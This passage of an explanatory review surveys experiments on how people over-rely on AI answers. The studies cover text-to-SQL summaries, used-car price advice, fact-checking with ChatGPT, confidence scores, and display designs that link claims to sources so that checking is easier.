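More than half of the wrong answers in each group came from queries that ran normally and returned a believable result. Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues call such mistakes "deceptive failures" in *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation* and propose that software should check for them. In one question, Ipeirotis and Zheng asked how many authors were named Adam. The right answer was 21, but four of the ten people with the AI tool submitted a query that also matched the surname Adams and returned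 39. A summary, a one-cell table and a bar graph would all have shown 39, but a list of the matching authors would have included Douglas Adams, a sign that the query was wrong.

### When the text and the graph disagree

In all of these examples, people had to find an error that agreement between the formats would have hidden. A rendering error should be easier to catch, because the summary contradicts the graph beside it, but experiments with ordinary charts suggest that readers often fail to reconcile text and graph. In those experiments, the researchers wrote the text themselves and did not present it as AI-written.

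Kong, Liu and Karahalios (2019), in *Trust and Recall of Information across Varying Degrees of Title-Visualization Misalignment*, gave people charts with misleading titles. Some titles emphasised something other than what the chart highlighted, and others contradicted the chart. More people detected bias when the title contradicted the chart, but most still considered the chart impartial. When people later recalled the chart's message, their accounts matched the title more often than the chart. If the same happens with AI answers, a nurse who reads "Ward A had the higher rate" above a graph showing the opposite may well remember Ward A as having the higher rate.

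When a chart and its caption emphasise different things, readers often remember what stands out in the chart. For *Towards Understanding How Readers Integrate Charts and Captions* (2021), Kim, Setlur and Agrawala first asked people to mark the most noticeable parts of line charts. They then showed other people the charts with captions and asked what they had learnt. When the caption described a prominent feature, such as a large peak, readers usually reported it. When it described a minor feature, they tended to ignore the caption and report something more prominent from the chart. The captions were accurate, so the experiment did not test whether people could spot a mistake. But the results suggest that if a summary describes a small dip and omits a huge spike shown in the graph, many readers will remember the spike without questioning the omission.

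In *The Curious Case of Combining Text and Visualization*, Ottley, Kaszowska and colleagues (2019) tracked the eyes of people working out a probability from several related numbers. People identified the important information more easily with a graphic but extracted it more easily from text. This was also true when they had both, which suggests that they did not combine the two very well. Someone who uses the graph to find the relevant part and then reads the number from the text is using both formats sensibly, but may never compare the same number in each.

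This inattention reduces the benefit of showing a second format. In the earlier calculation, a reader who noticed every difference between the summary and the graph cut the error rate from 14.5% to 10%. If the reader notices only half of the differences and accepts all the other answers, about 12.4% of the accepted summaries will be wrong, so the error rate falls by less than half as much.

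## Testing whether added material makes wrong answers more convincing

An added format could go unused, or it could make people more willing to accept a wrong answer. The LinkQ sessions suggested that the second can happen, but they had no comparison group. The experiments below compared people who had extra material with people who did not. None compared text alone with text plus a table and a graph of the same query result, so their evidence is indirect.

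### Judging used-car prices with divided advice

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. All had bought or assessed a used car, but none was a dealer. Each person judged 16 listings with photographs and specifications such as mileage and year, and was shown advice from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model. Three car experts had decided the right answers without seeing the advice.

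The team ran the model three times for each car, once with the photographs, once with the specifications, and once with both. Every run also included the asking price. The run with both produced the overall advice, which every participant saw. One group of 60 people saw only this advice. The other three groups of 60 also saw the assessments from the other two runs, a short written explanation, or both. The team chose the listings so that the overall advice was right for 12 of each person's 16 cars (75%).

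| What people saw | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| Overall advice and separate assessments | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| Overall advice and explanation | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| Overall advice, separate assessments and explanations | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

When the groups with and without explanations were combined, the separate assessments raised acceptance of right advice from 69.8% to 74.7% and lowered rejection of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%. Both changes were statistically significant. The share of correct decisions rose by only about two percentage points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.074).

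Explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Rejection of wrong advice fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change that could not be distinguished from chance. People with explanations made significantly more correct decisions (p = 0.025), but only on the planned one-sided test. Mishra and colleagues warn against concluding that the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong, because the effect on acceptance did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice.

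### How accuracy can rise without better judgement

The advice was right three times out of four, so people who accepted more of it tended to score better, regardless of how they chose what to accept. Suppose that acceptance rises by five percentage points for both right and wrong advice. For every 100 cars, people get 75 × 0.05 = 3.75 more decisions right and 25 × 0.05 = 1.25 more wrong, a net gain of 2.5. People need no skill at spotting errors to achieve this gain, which is close to the gain from the separate assessments.

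A simple measure of discrimination, the ability to tell right advice from wrong, is how much more often people accept right advice than wrong advice. Without the separate assessments, people accepted 69.8% of the right advice and 58.1% of the wrong advice, a gap of 11.7 points. With the assessments, they accepted 74.7% of the right advice and 64.2% of the wrong advice, a gap of 10.5 points, so they followed the AI more often but were no better at choosing when to follow it.

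If people kept to these acceptance rates with a less accurate tool, the separate assessments would reduce accuracy once the advice was right less than about 55% of the time. LinkQ was right on 54% of its "intersection" questions, so the assessments would not have helped there. People might become more careful with a tool that often failed, but the participants in the car experiment never learnt whether their decisions were right, and users of a data tool often don't either.

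Every group also did worse than the AI alone. Accepting all the advice would have given the right answer for 75% of the cars, while the best group got 66.9% right. For every 100 cars, people in that group rejected 17.0 pieces of right advice and 8.9 pieces of wrong advice, which gives 75 − 17.0 + 8.9 = 66.9. Because right advice was three times as common as wrong advice, they had to reject wrong advice at more than three times the rate of right advice to beat the AI. They rejected 22.6% of the right advice, so they needed to reject at least 68% of the wrong advice, but they rejected 35.4% of it.

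Nobody in the experiment worked without AI advice, so the results don't show whether the advice improved on people's own judgement.

### Agreement persuaded people and conflict did not warn them

The two separate assessments agreed for half of the cars and conflicted for the other half. Mishra and colleagues expected people to treat a conflict as a warning, but the display changed behaviour only when the assessments agreed:

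| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments agreed, but people could not see them | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| Assessments agreed, and people could see them | 80.0% | 25.0% |
| Assessments conflicted, but people could not see them | 68.8% | 46.2% |
| Assessments conflicted, and people could see them | 69.4% | 46.7% |

When people could see that the assessments agreed, they rejected only a quarter of the wrong advice. But agreement didn't make the advice more likely to be right, because the team had chosen the cars so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. The two assessments also came from the same model, so both could contain the same mistake about a car's value. Mishra and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Yousif, Aboody and Keil in which people treated agreement between sources that depended on each other as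 independent confirmation, even after learning that only independent support should count.

It is less clear why people ignored the conflicts. The display did not explain what a conflict meant, and each explanation covered only the photographs or only the specifications. The team did not record what people viewed, and some may not have looked at the separate assessments at all. People do not always ignore conflicts, though. In a 2024 experiment by Lu, Wang and Yin, a second opinion that disagreed with the AI made people rely on the AI less, whether or not the AI was right.

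The results for wrong advice come from few cars, with eight wrong listings in each half. Even people who could not see the separate assessments rejected wrong advice somewhat more often when the assessments conflicted, perhaps because those cars looked odd anyway.

Photographs and specifications are also inputs, not output formats. A photograph can show a dent that the specifications leave out, whereas a summary, table and graph usually repeat one result. The car assessments therefore had more scope to correct each other than three formats from one query would have. But two opinions about a price can reasonably differ, while if a summary gives 21 infections and the table beside it gives 12, at least one of them is wrong. People might react more to contradictory figures than they did to conflicting opinions.

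### What would change if agreement carried information

In real tools, agreement between assessments often does carry some information about whether the advice is right. Suppose the overall advice had still been right for 75% of the cars, but for 90% of those on which the assessments agreed and 60% of those on which they conflicted. If people had accepted and rejected advice at the rates in the table above, showing them the assessments would have raised their accuracy from 63.6% to 67.4%, a larger gain than in the experiment.

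People would also have discriminated better between right and wrong advice. The gap in acceptance would have grown from about 14 points to 18, because people would have accepted more answers from the half that deserved it. But they would still have accepted three-quarters of the wrong answers in that half. Trusting answers because the formats agree helps only to the extent that agreement is evidence of a right answer, and it is little evidence when the formats share one query result.

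Mishra and colleagues suggest showing separate assessments only when they conflict, so that people still get the warning but aren't falsely reassured when the assessments agree. This would help only if conflicts predicted errors and people took notice of them. Their participants took no notice of conflicts, so a tool would probably have to state how often its advice is wrong when the assessments conflict.

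### Explanations beside a confidence score

Explanations might help more when people know as much about the task as the AI does. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that earlier studies had mostly used an AI that was much better at the task than the participants. Explanations in those studies brought people closer to the AI's accuracy, but the AI alone would have been more accurate.

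Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online to decide whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or to answer logic questions from a law-school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Some people worked alone. The rest saw the AI's answer with a confidence score, and most of them also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was usually highlighting of words that had influenced the AI. For the logic questions, it was a short argument that a researcher had written.

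On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone and 89% of the time when they saw the AI's answer and confidence score, which was also better than the AI alone. When they also saw highlights explaining the AI's answer, they were right 88% of the time. Explanations did not significantly improve overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong, so the effects largely cancelled out.

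The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, people who saw an explanation of its answer did about 5% better than those who saw only the confidence score. Bansal and colleagues think this may be because most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews were obvious, so participants who noticed a few may have learnt to rely on the AI less, however convincing its highlights looked.

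The confidence score was a useful warning, unlike agreement in the car experiment. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, seven of the AI's eight mistakes on 50 beer reviews were among the 25 on which it was least confident. They had first adjusted the model's confidence scores because the original ones were a poor guide to its accuracy. But every group with AI advice saw a score, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from it. People also learnt after each answer whether they were right, and earned a bonus for high accuracy.

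The team also tried showing evidence for both possible answers when the AI was less confident. People then agreed with the AI less often on those items, as the team had hoped. But doubting an answer only helps if people then find a better one, and their overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

### Source passages and explanations in fact-checking

An explanation tells people why the AI gave an answer, while a source lets them check it. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested whether people judge claims better with both. They asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each. One claim was that only one spacecraft had visited Neptune and that the planet had more than 13 moons. Other people had written the claims to be hard to check.

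The team divided participants into five groups of 16. One group saw only the claims. Another also saw ten Wikipedia passages found by a search program. A third saw ChatGPT explain, based on the same passages, why the claim was true or false. A fourth saw both the passages and the explanation, and a fifth saw two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing for the claim and one against it. ChatGPT's verdict was right for 78% of the claims.

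| What people saw with the claim | Accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people were right 74% of the time with an explanation and 73% with passages, and they took about one minute per claim with an explanation instead of two and a half. A test of overall accuracy alone would favour explanations, but when the explanation was wrong, people who read it did worse than people given neither an explanation nor passages.

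Adding the passages protected people less than one might expect. When ChatGPT was wrong, people who saw both the passages and its explanation were right 43% of the time, compared with 35% for those who saw only the explanation. Si and colleagues claim that the combination significantly reduced over-reliance, but their test of this difference was not significant (p = 0.15). People who saw only the passages were right 54% of the time on the same claims, so adding an explanation may have made people less accurate, but the groups were so small that this difference could also be chance. Weighting the results by how often ChatGPT was right gives an overall accuracy of about 77% for people who saw both. A modest overall benefit is therefore possible, but the experiment was too small to establish one.

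People shown both the explanation and the passages took about 2.7 minutes per claim, and most said they based their judgement on the passages, so they don't seem to have ignored the passages. Part of the problem was that ChatGPT had worked from the same passages. ChatGPT's verdicts were right 80% of the time when the search found all the necessary evidence, but 68% when it missed some. Readers could find a misquotation by comparing the explanation with the passages, but they couldn't find a fact that was missing from both.

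Showing people ChatGPT's arguments both for and against a claim reduced over-reliance, but people then had to choose between two plausible cases, and they did worse when ChatGPT's single verdict would have been right. For example, one false claim ranked the baseball manager Joe Torre third for career wins. ChatGPT's argument against the claim correctly ranked him fifth, but its argument for the claim repeated that he was third, and some people believed it.

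Si and colleagues used GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. When people saw only its explanation and correctly rejected it, about 41% of the reasons they gave were that the explanation contradicted itself. Newer models are wrong less often, but they probably also contradict themselves less, which would remove one of the easiest ways to spot a wrong answer. In the car experiment, people were similarly willing to accept wrong advice from GPT-5.1, though the task was different. Mishra and colleagues also cite a 2025 study of language models by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, in which people relied less on wrong answers in particular when the explanation was inconsistent.

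An explanation can also be flawed when the answer is right. Si and colleagues scored ChatGPT's explanations by their verdicts, not their reasoning. Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues point out that researchers have studied the effects of wrong advice but neglected those of wrong explanations.

### Explanations as text, graphics and speech

Robbemond, Inel and Gadiraju (2022), in *Understanding the Role of Explanation Modality in AI-assisted Decision-making*, came closer to comparing formats. They asked 375 people to rate the credibility of online claims from 1 to 100. One group worked unaided. The other five each received an AI assessment with an explanation as text, graphics, audio, graphics with text, or graphics with audio.

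People who had explanations were more accurate than those who worked unaided. Text and audio worked better than graphics, and graphics worked better with text or audio than alone. Similarly, in the weather game, text and a graph together worked better than a graph alone. In both cases, most of the benefit may have come from the text.

The experiment provides little evidence about over-reliance, because Robbemond and colleagues built each explanation from values that matched the claim's known credibility. The advice therefore supported the right answer, and the most persuasive format would also have made people most accurate. The group without explanations also received no AI assessment, so its lower accuracy doesn't show what the explanations added to the advice.

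Robbemond and colleagues also summarise some earlier experiments. In one by Szymanski and colleagues (2021), people preferred graphical explanations but were better at identifying the reading time of a news article when the explanations were in text. Yang and colleagues found that graphical explanations raised people's trust in a program that sorted items into categories, but could also lead them to accept its mistakes. Park and colleagues had a more encouraging result with a system that answered questions about pictures. Its written and visual explanations complemented each other, and people who had explanations were better at judging whether its answers were right, perhaps because they could check the answers against the picture.

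Readers differ here too, as the nurses with high and low graph literacy did. *Examining Interactions Between User Characteristics and Explanation Modalities on Inducing Complementarity* describes a geography-guessing game in which the effect of an explanation's format depended partly on people's experience and openness.

### Does a graph persuade by its mere presence?

In 2014 Aner Tal and Brian Wansink published a study suggesting that a graph can make a claim more convincing even when it adds no information. People read that a new drug had reduced the share of patients who caught a cold from 87% to 47%. Some of them also saw a bar graph of these two numbers. According to a Cornell University press release on Newswise, 96.6% of those who saw the graph believed that the drug worked. Of the 31 people who did not see the graph, 21 (68%) believed it.

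In a second experiment, the graph did not help people remember how much the drug reduced illness. People who said they believed in science were the most confident in the drug after seeing the graph. Tal and Wansink concluded that the effect was probably "due to the association of such elements with science" (quoted in Lab Online's *Sometimes a graph is just a graph*).

Dragicevic and Jansen, in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?* (2018), suspected that the graph might simply have helped people understand the numbers. Tal and Wansink's recall test could not rule this out, because it asked people, about half an hour later, to repeat one figure from the text. Dragicevic and Jansen tested understanding better by asking people to imagine 20 people who would all catch a cold without the drug, and to say how many would still catch one with it. For a fall from 87% to 47%, the answer is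 20 × 47/87, or about 11.

Four replications included 623 people in total. In the first, 87% of people with the graph believed that the drug worked, compared with 90% of people without it. The next two also found no sign that the graph persuaded people. Most of these participants lived outside the United States, where the original study took place, so the fourth replication recruited Americans. Across all four, text with a graph was no more persuasive than text alone, and sometimes less.

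The graph may have helped people understand the drug's effect a little. In the first replication, the average error on the comprehension question was about 35% smaller with the graph. But the text in that experiment spelt out numbers as words, which are awkward to compare. In the next two replications, people without the graph saw numerals instead, and the average errors were only 9% and 22% smaller with the graph. Those differences could be due to chance.

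These results are good evidence against a large, general effect. The original experiments had only 61 and 56 participants, and the *Blinded with science* entry in FORRT's database of replications lists only one attempt, by Dragicevic and Jansen, which it marks as failed. However, 90% of the people in the first replication believed in the drug without a graph, so a graph could have persuaded few more. Dragicevic and Jansen also cite solid evidence from another study that graphs can persuade people more than tables in some contexts, though perhaps because they convey more information.

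The drug experiments measured how much people believed a claim, and didn't ask anyone to judge a wrong answer. The weather game measured people's confidence in their own decisions, which rose when the text came with a graph. Designers therefore have little reason to fear that a plain bar graph will make any claim look scientific, but they still need to test whether it makes people too sure of a wrong one.

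### What separates helpful additions from persuasive ones

Before recruiting any users, a designer can check whether an added view tends to look different when the answer is wrong, by counting how often a warning sign appears beside right answers and beside wrong ones:

| Warning sign | Appears with wrong answers | Appears with right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence, in the beer reviews | 88% (7 of 8) | 43% (18 of 42) |
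| Conflict between assessments, in the car experiment | 50% | 50% |
| Mismatch between summary and graph, with the error rates assumed earlier | 38% | 5% |

Low confidence was about twice as common with wrong answers as with right ones, so people had good reason to check low-confidence answers more carefully. The conflicts between car assessments could not have helped anyone. A mismatch between a summary and a graph is a strong warning, but under those assumptions 62% of wrong summaries would still have a matching graph. The car experiment suggests that people may find such a match reassuring.

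Readers also need material they can use without relying on the AI's own argument. Mishra and colleagues draw on Fok and Weld's argument that explanations are most useful when people can use them to verify an answer. The separate assessments gave car buyers two more opinions from the model but no new evidence about the car. Recent sale prices of similar cars might have helped more, because buyers could have compared them with the asking price. In the fact-checking experiment, some people saw both passages and an explanation. Those who correctly rejected the explanation mostly gave information from the passages as their reason.

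The tool that named the wrong hospital ward could have added a fluent explanation, such as "Ward A had 12 infections and Ward B had 9, so Ward A had the higher rate." Both figures are correct, and the nurse may find this sentence more convincing than the ward's name alone. But it omits the patient-days, which would have given her a reason to reject the answer.

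## Designing a display that makes checking easier

The nurse can read "Ward A" in a second, but she might need ten minutes to look up the patient-days and work out both wards' infection rates. If the table gave the patient-days and rates, she could check the answer almost as quickly as she read it. Researchers have tried several ways of making checks easier, but mostly with mazes, biographies and collections of documents, so their results apply only indirectly to a summary, table and graph of one query result.

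### What a check costs

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people decide whether to check an AI's answer by weighing the effort against the benefit, often without noticing. They can do the task themselves, verify the answer (perhaps using an explanation), or accept it unchecked. Accepting it takes almost no effort, unlike the other two options, but risks a mistake. On this account, people over-rely on AI when checking looks like too much trouble for what they might gain.

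This could be why explanations so often fail to reduce over-reliance. In one earlier experiment, reading the AI's argument took about as much effort as reading the passage and answering the question unaided. In another, people estimated the calories in a plate of food from a photograph. The AI's explanation listed the ingredients, but estimating and adding up their calories was about as hard as judging the whole plate, so the list did little to make the AI's answer easier to check.

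Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with 731 people, who tried to find the exit of a maze with advice from a simulated AI:

| What the team varied or measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Difficulty of the maze | In easy mazes, explanations made no difference to over-reliance. In harder mazes, they reduced it. |
| Effort needed to understand the explanation | Explanations that were easier to understand reduced over-reliance more. |
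| Payment for a correct answer | People over-relied less when they could earn more. |
| How much money an explanation was worth to people | People valued explanations more when they were easy to understand and when the maze was hard. |

A route through a maze is unusually easy to check, because anyone can trace it and see whether it hits a wall, but few explanations of a database query can be checked so easily. Other experiments have had less encouraging results. *The effects of explanations on automation bias* (Vered, Livni and colleagues, 2023) tested several kinds of explanation in a game and a simulated radiology task. People finished faster, but the explanations did not reduce automation bias and sometimes increased it. The type of explanation may matter. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, explanations based on the features behind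 a prediction increased over-reliance, while people made better decisions with explanations based on examples. For a data tool, the closest equivalent of an example is probably a few of the actual records.

A designer can estimate what an easier check is worth. In an earlier example, a check saved £2 on average, so at £20 an hour it was worth doing only if it took less than six minutes. Cutting a 12-minute check to one minute would reduce its cost from £4 to about 33p. If the new display also raised the chance of finding an error from 50% to 90%, each check would save £3.60 on average instead of £2.

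People also have to know that a check is short before they start it. A link labelled "Details" could open anything from one line to 40 lines of code, but people can tell from "See these 9 infections" that the check will be quick.

### When a faster check is a worse one

A display that saves time doesn't always make errors easier to find. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of supporting information for checking an AI's work. They asked 162 people in the United States to judge 15 answers about three articles on threatened animals. The answers covered details such as where a study took place and what it found, and on average 30% of them were wrong.

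One group of 54 had each article in full. Another saw the three paragraphs that a keyword search ranked as most relevant to the answer. The third read an explanation of the answer by a language model. The last two rows of this table are calculated from the averages above them, so they are approximate:

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a correct judgement | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
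| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Trust in the AI's answers, out of 7 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Right answers rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but there was a large difference in over-reliance. People with the AI explanation caught significantly fewer errors than either of the other groups, but felt just as sure of their judgements. People with the three paragraphs did not over-rely in this way, but they saved only about 13 seconds per correct judgement instead of 20, and they rejected more correct answers.

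Irons and colleagues left out responses from people who had hardly opened the supporting information. So the people who accepted wrong answers had mostly looked at the explanations first. For the same reason, the results don't show how often people would skip the check altogether.

The instructions made the explanations especially persuasive. The team asked the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, although it sometimes argued against them. But participants read that "a different AI will check the answer". A model that actually looked for faults might have misled fewer people.

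Irons and colleagues relate their results to older research on automation. In that research, systems that gather information tend to help people, while systems that recommend decisions make people less likely to notice errors. This suggests that a data tool should find the evidence and let readers draw their own conclusions. However, extracts can omit something important. When an answer combined several points from an article, people with the full text were significantly more accurate than those with the AI explanation. They also seemed to do better than those with three extracted paragraphs, but that difference could be due to chance. A tool that shows an extract should therefore also let people open the whole source.

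### Linking each claim to its figures and source

In a plain display of text, a table and a graph, readers have to work out which cell and which bar a sentence refers to. The tool could highlight the matching cell and bar when the nurse points at a number in the summary, and a click could open the records behind them.

In *VArify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied what happens without such links. They watched five graduate students use a chatbot about food and health, with two tables of the data behind its answers. The team had added errors and warned the students that there might be some. Most of the students said or showed that they read the answer first and then looked through the tables for entries that matched it. One stopped after checking "a couple of strings of information". Some students wrongly thought that rows near the top, or items that appeared repeatedly, were more important.

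The team then built VArify, which links the names of foods, chemicals and diseases in an answer to a diagram of the data. Users can open a relationship in the diagram to read its source sentence in a research paper. One of the six food scientists who tried VArify doubted a claim that blueberries contain curcumin, a compound found in turmeric. The source described researchers injecting curcumin into blueberries. A summary, table and graph would all have repeated this mistake, because it was already in the database.

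The same participant wondered why the tool had found so few foods related to heart disease, and discovered that it had searched for "pulmonary heart disease", a narrower condition. When the participant chose the right entry and reran the query, more results appeared. In both cases, the participant needed some knowledge of the subject to become suspicious, and the links then made the suspicion easy to check. As the team acknowledges, a link from a name to a diagram shows only where the item appears, so the reader still has to judge whether the evidence supports the claim.

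Links lead only to what the tool has used, so a display also needs to show what it left out. *VizCopilot* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) does this for an office chatbot that answers questions from a company's emails and files. A map beside the chat shows all the files, grouped by topic, and highlights the ones the chatbot used. If someone asks about marketing and no marketing files are highlighted, the user can see that something has gone wrong.

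Fourteen people tried VizCopilot with data from an invented company of about 1,000 employees. The chatbot treated employees who shared a name as one person, and ten of the 14 participants noticed this mistake by looking at the files on the map. They had all used a version without the map first, so practice may have helped. Participants were also less likely to check answers to questions that felt simple, and they often misjudged which questions were simple.

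Neither study measured how quickly or accurately people checked answers. Both show that some people can use linked evidence to trace an error, but not that it helps people catch more errors or over-rely on AI less. The VArify paper recommends a controlled comparison with planted errors as the next step.

For a question about figures, a few lines of text can do much of what the map does. They should give each measure's definition and denominator, the dates, the filters and the amount of missing data, for example "30 of 30 days, 2 of 14 wards, 3 records without a date". The denominator should be in the table itself, because the reader has to compare it with the count.

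### Letting code produce the figures

A designer can avoid most rendering errors by having ordinary code build the table and graph from the query result. Code can also insert the numbers into the summary, so that the model writes "Ward B had a rate of" and the code supplies 7.5.

The description of the query should also come from the query itself. If the model writes the description separately, it may describe the intended query rather than the one that ran. Suppose the nurse asks about September, but the query stops at the start of 30 September and so leaves out that day. The model might still write "September", whereas code that reads the date filter would print "1 to 29 September", showing that a day is missing.

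When code supplies all the figures, the summary, table and graph will almost always agree, so their agreement is even weaker evidence that the answer is right. A designer who takes this approach shouldn't invite users to cross-check the formats, which would waste their time and reassure them for no good reason. Users would do better to check the definition, the filters and some of the records.

The display should label any content the model wrote. LinkQ marks such content with a caution icon, but a more specific label would be more useful. For example, "Figures calculated from ward records; wording by AI" distinguishes the figures from the wording, which need different checks. It might also help people like the analysts who distrusted accurate tables because they didn't know how the software had made them.

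VArify had a similar problem. It sometimes answered part of a question from the model's general knowledge instead of the database. One participant noticed that an answer mentioned honey but the diagram did not, and guessed that this was why. A label on the parts drawn from general knowledge would have made guessing unnecessary. A model also writes the summary of evidence that VArify shows before an answer, and the tool's designers warn that readers who treat the summary as complete may overlook what it omits. Some VizCopilot users distrusted AI summaries of the files for much the same reason and wanted the tool to point them to the right file instead.

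### Showing which parts are uncertain

People can better decide when to check an answer if they know how certain it is. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested this with 30 pilots in a flight simulator, who used an aid to help them detect and deal with ice on the aircraft. Half of the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the others saw continually updated information about its confidence. The second group had fewer ice-related stalls and were more likely to change their response when it wasn't working.

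Showing an AI's confidence does not always improve people's decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked people to predict others' incomes with help from an AI. People followed the AI more when its confidence was high, so their trust was better calibrated, but their decisions were not more accurate. This may be because they had little knowledge that the AI lacked, and so could not correct its mistakes. Similarly, a low confidence score on a data answer would make the nurse rely on it less, but would not lead to a better decision if the nurse had no way of finding the right answer.

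A confidence score also has to measure how reliable the whole answer is. VArify's designers did not show one because their system had no reliable value for this. The closest thing was a score for how alike two names are, which could have been misleadingly high for a match between "heart disease" and "pulmonary heart disease". A sentence naming the doubtful step, such as "'Diagnosis' could mean the diagnosis on admission or at discharge", is easier to act on than "82% confident".

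Tools can also mark doubtful parts of the text, or hide them. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) compared these approaches in a study of 148 IBM employees. Each read four AI-written biographies in which about 43% of the facts were wrong, then judged whether a related statement was correct. They could open a Wikipedia page to check.

| How the biography appeared | Trust, out of 5 | Statements judged correctly |
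|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.22 | 78% |
| Doubtful facts highlighted | 3.23 | 66% |
| Reliable facts highlighted | 3.31 | 78% |
| Doubtful facts removed | 3.87 | 86% |
| Doubtful facts made vague | 3.87 | 90% |

People trusted the AI significantly more when the tool removed doubtful facts from a biography or made them vague. They also judged more statements correctly than people who saw those facts highlighted, partly because readers are less likely to accept a false statement if the biography doesn't contain it.

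The extra trust was justified in this experiment because human annotators had labelled the facts and the researchers had corrected the vague versions by hand. A real tool would have to detect doubtful facts itself. Suppose it detects 70% of the wrong facts and mistakenly flags 10% of the right ones. Of every 100 facts, it would remove about 30 wrong ones and 6 right ones. About 13 of the remaining 64 (one in five) would still be wrong, and they would appear in a text that readers now trust more. Highlighting would leave the same 13 errors unmarked, but readers could see which facts the tool had flagged and judge those for themselves.

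Highlighting can raise trust too. *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, each with 104 IBM employees. They tested six ways of using colours and numbers to show how well each part of an answer matched a source. In the first experiment, all six raised trust, and people thought three of them made accuracy easier to judge. In the second, five raised trust, but none made accuracy seem easier to judge, and two made it seem harder. The answers in the second experiment had more coloured words, which may have distracted people.

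People who first thought the answer was accurate tended to trust the AI less once they saw the colours, while those who had noticed its errors tended to trust it more. This is a promising sign of calibration, but Do and colleagues collected only ratings and rankings and didn't test whether anyone found more errors. In *Addressing Uncertainty in LLM Outputs for Trust Calibration Through Visualization*, Armstrong, Anderson and colleagues describe eight other ways to mark uncertainty visually in summaries, which a designer could test in the same way.

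Colour may be more useful when readers can also click through to the source. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, gave 26 creative professionals an assistant that quoted from research on climate stories. In one version, a green, yellow or red underline showed how closely each quotation matched its source, and a click opened the source at the relevant passage. Participants hovered over citations and quotations about 21 times on average with this version and 3.5 times with the plain one. They hovered more often over doubtful quotations than over close matches.

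Xu and colleagues checked all 84 quotations flagged with yellow or red underlines and found that 79 were faulty, including 37 that the model had made up. They did not report checking the 1,256 with green underlines, so the number of faulty ones among them is unknown. Hovering is a weak form of checking. People's trust rose significantly, but the average number of sources they opened rose only from 1.8 to 2.6, which could be due to chance. A green underline shows that the words are in the source, but the source may be out of date, as one participant noticed.

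### Showing disagreement and what it means

Some people already check whether an AI's answers disagree. Testers who used the version of VizCopilot without the map asked the same question several times or reworded it to see whether the answer changed. This took a lot of time and rarely helped. A tool could run the comparison itself and show the result only when it matters.

In *One vs. Many*, Yoonjoo Lee and colleagues (2024) gave 252 people one or more AI-written passages answering the same question. When the passages were inconsistent, people thought the AI was less capable but understood the information better. The benefit was clearer with two passages than with three, so a tool probably shouldn't display every answer it generates.

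In the 2025 experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when they had sources or when the explanations were inconsistent. This supports showing people both a source and any contradictions that the tool has found. Editing an explanation until it reads smoothly would be a mistake, because it may remove the inconsistencies that make a reader suspicious.

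People may still ignore a conflict if they don't know what it means, as the car buyers seem to have done. Mishra and colleagues therefore propose drawing attention to conflicts and explaining their implications. For example, a tool could tell people how often the first of two separately written queries is likely to be wrong when their answers differ. In the earlier calculations, if each query was wrong for 10% of questions and they failed independently, their answers differed on 188 of every 1,000 questions. The first query was wrong on 98 of those 188, or about half. It was also wrong in about half of the conflicts when the queries shared some misreadings.

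A notice could therefore read, "Two readings of your question gave different answers. When this happens, the first answer is wrong about half the time." The real figure would have to come from tests of the tool. The notice should also explain the difference, for example that one query counted infections and the other calculated a rate, so that the nurse can choose in seconds the one she meant.

### Asking for a judgement before showing the answer

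People may not check an answer even when checking is quick. Cognitive forcing designs interrupt the habit of accepting an answer, for example by making people wait for the AI's advice or decide for themselves first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs with 199 people and found that they significantly reduced over-reliance compared with simple explanations.

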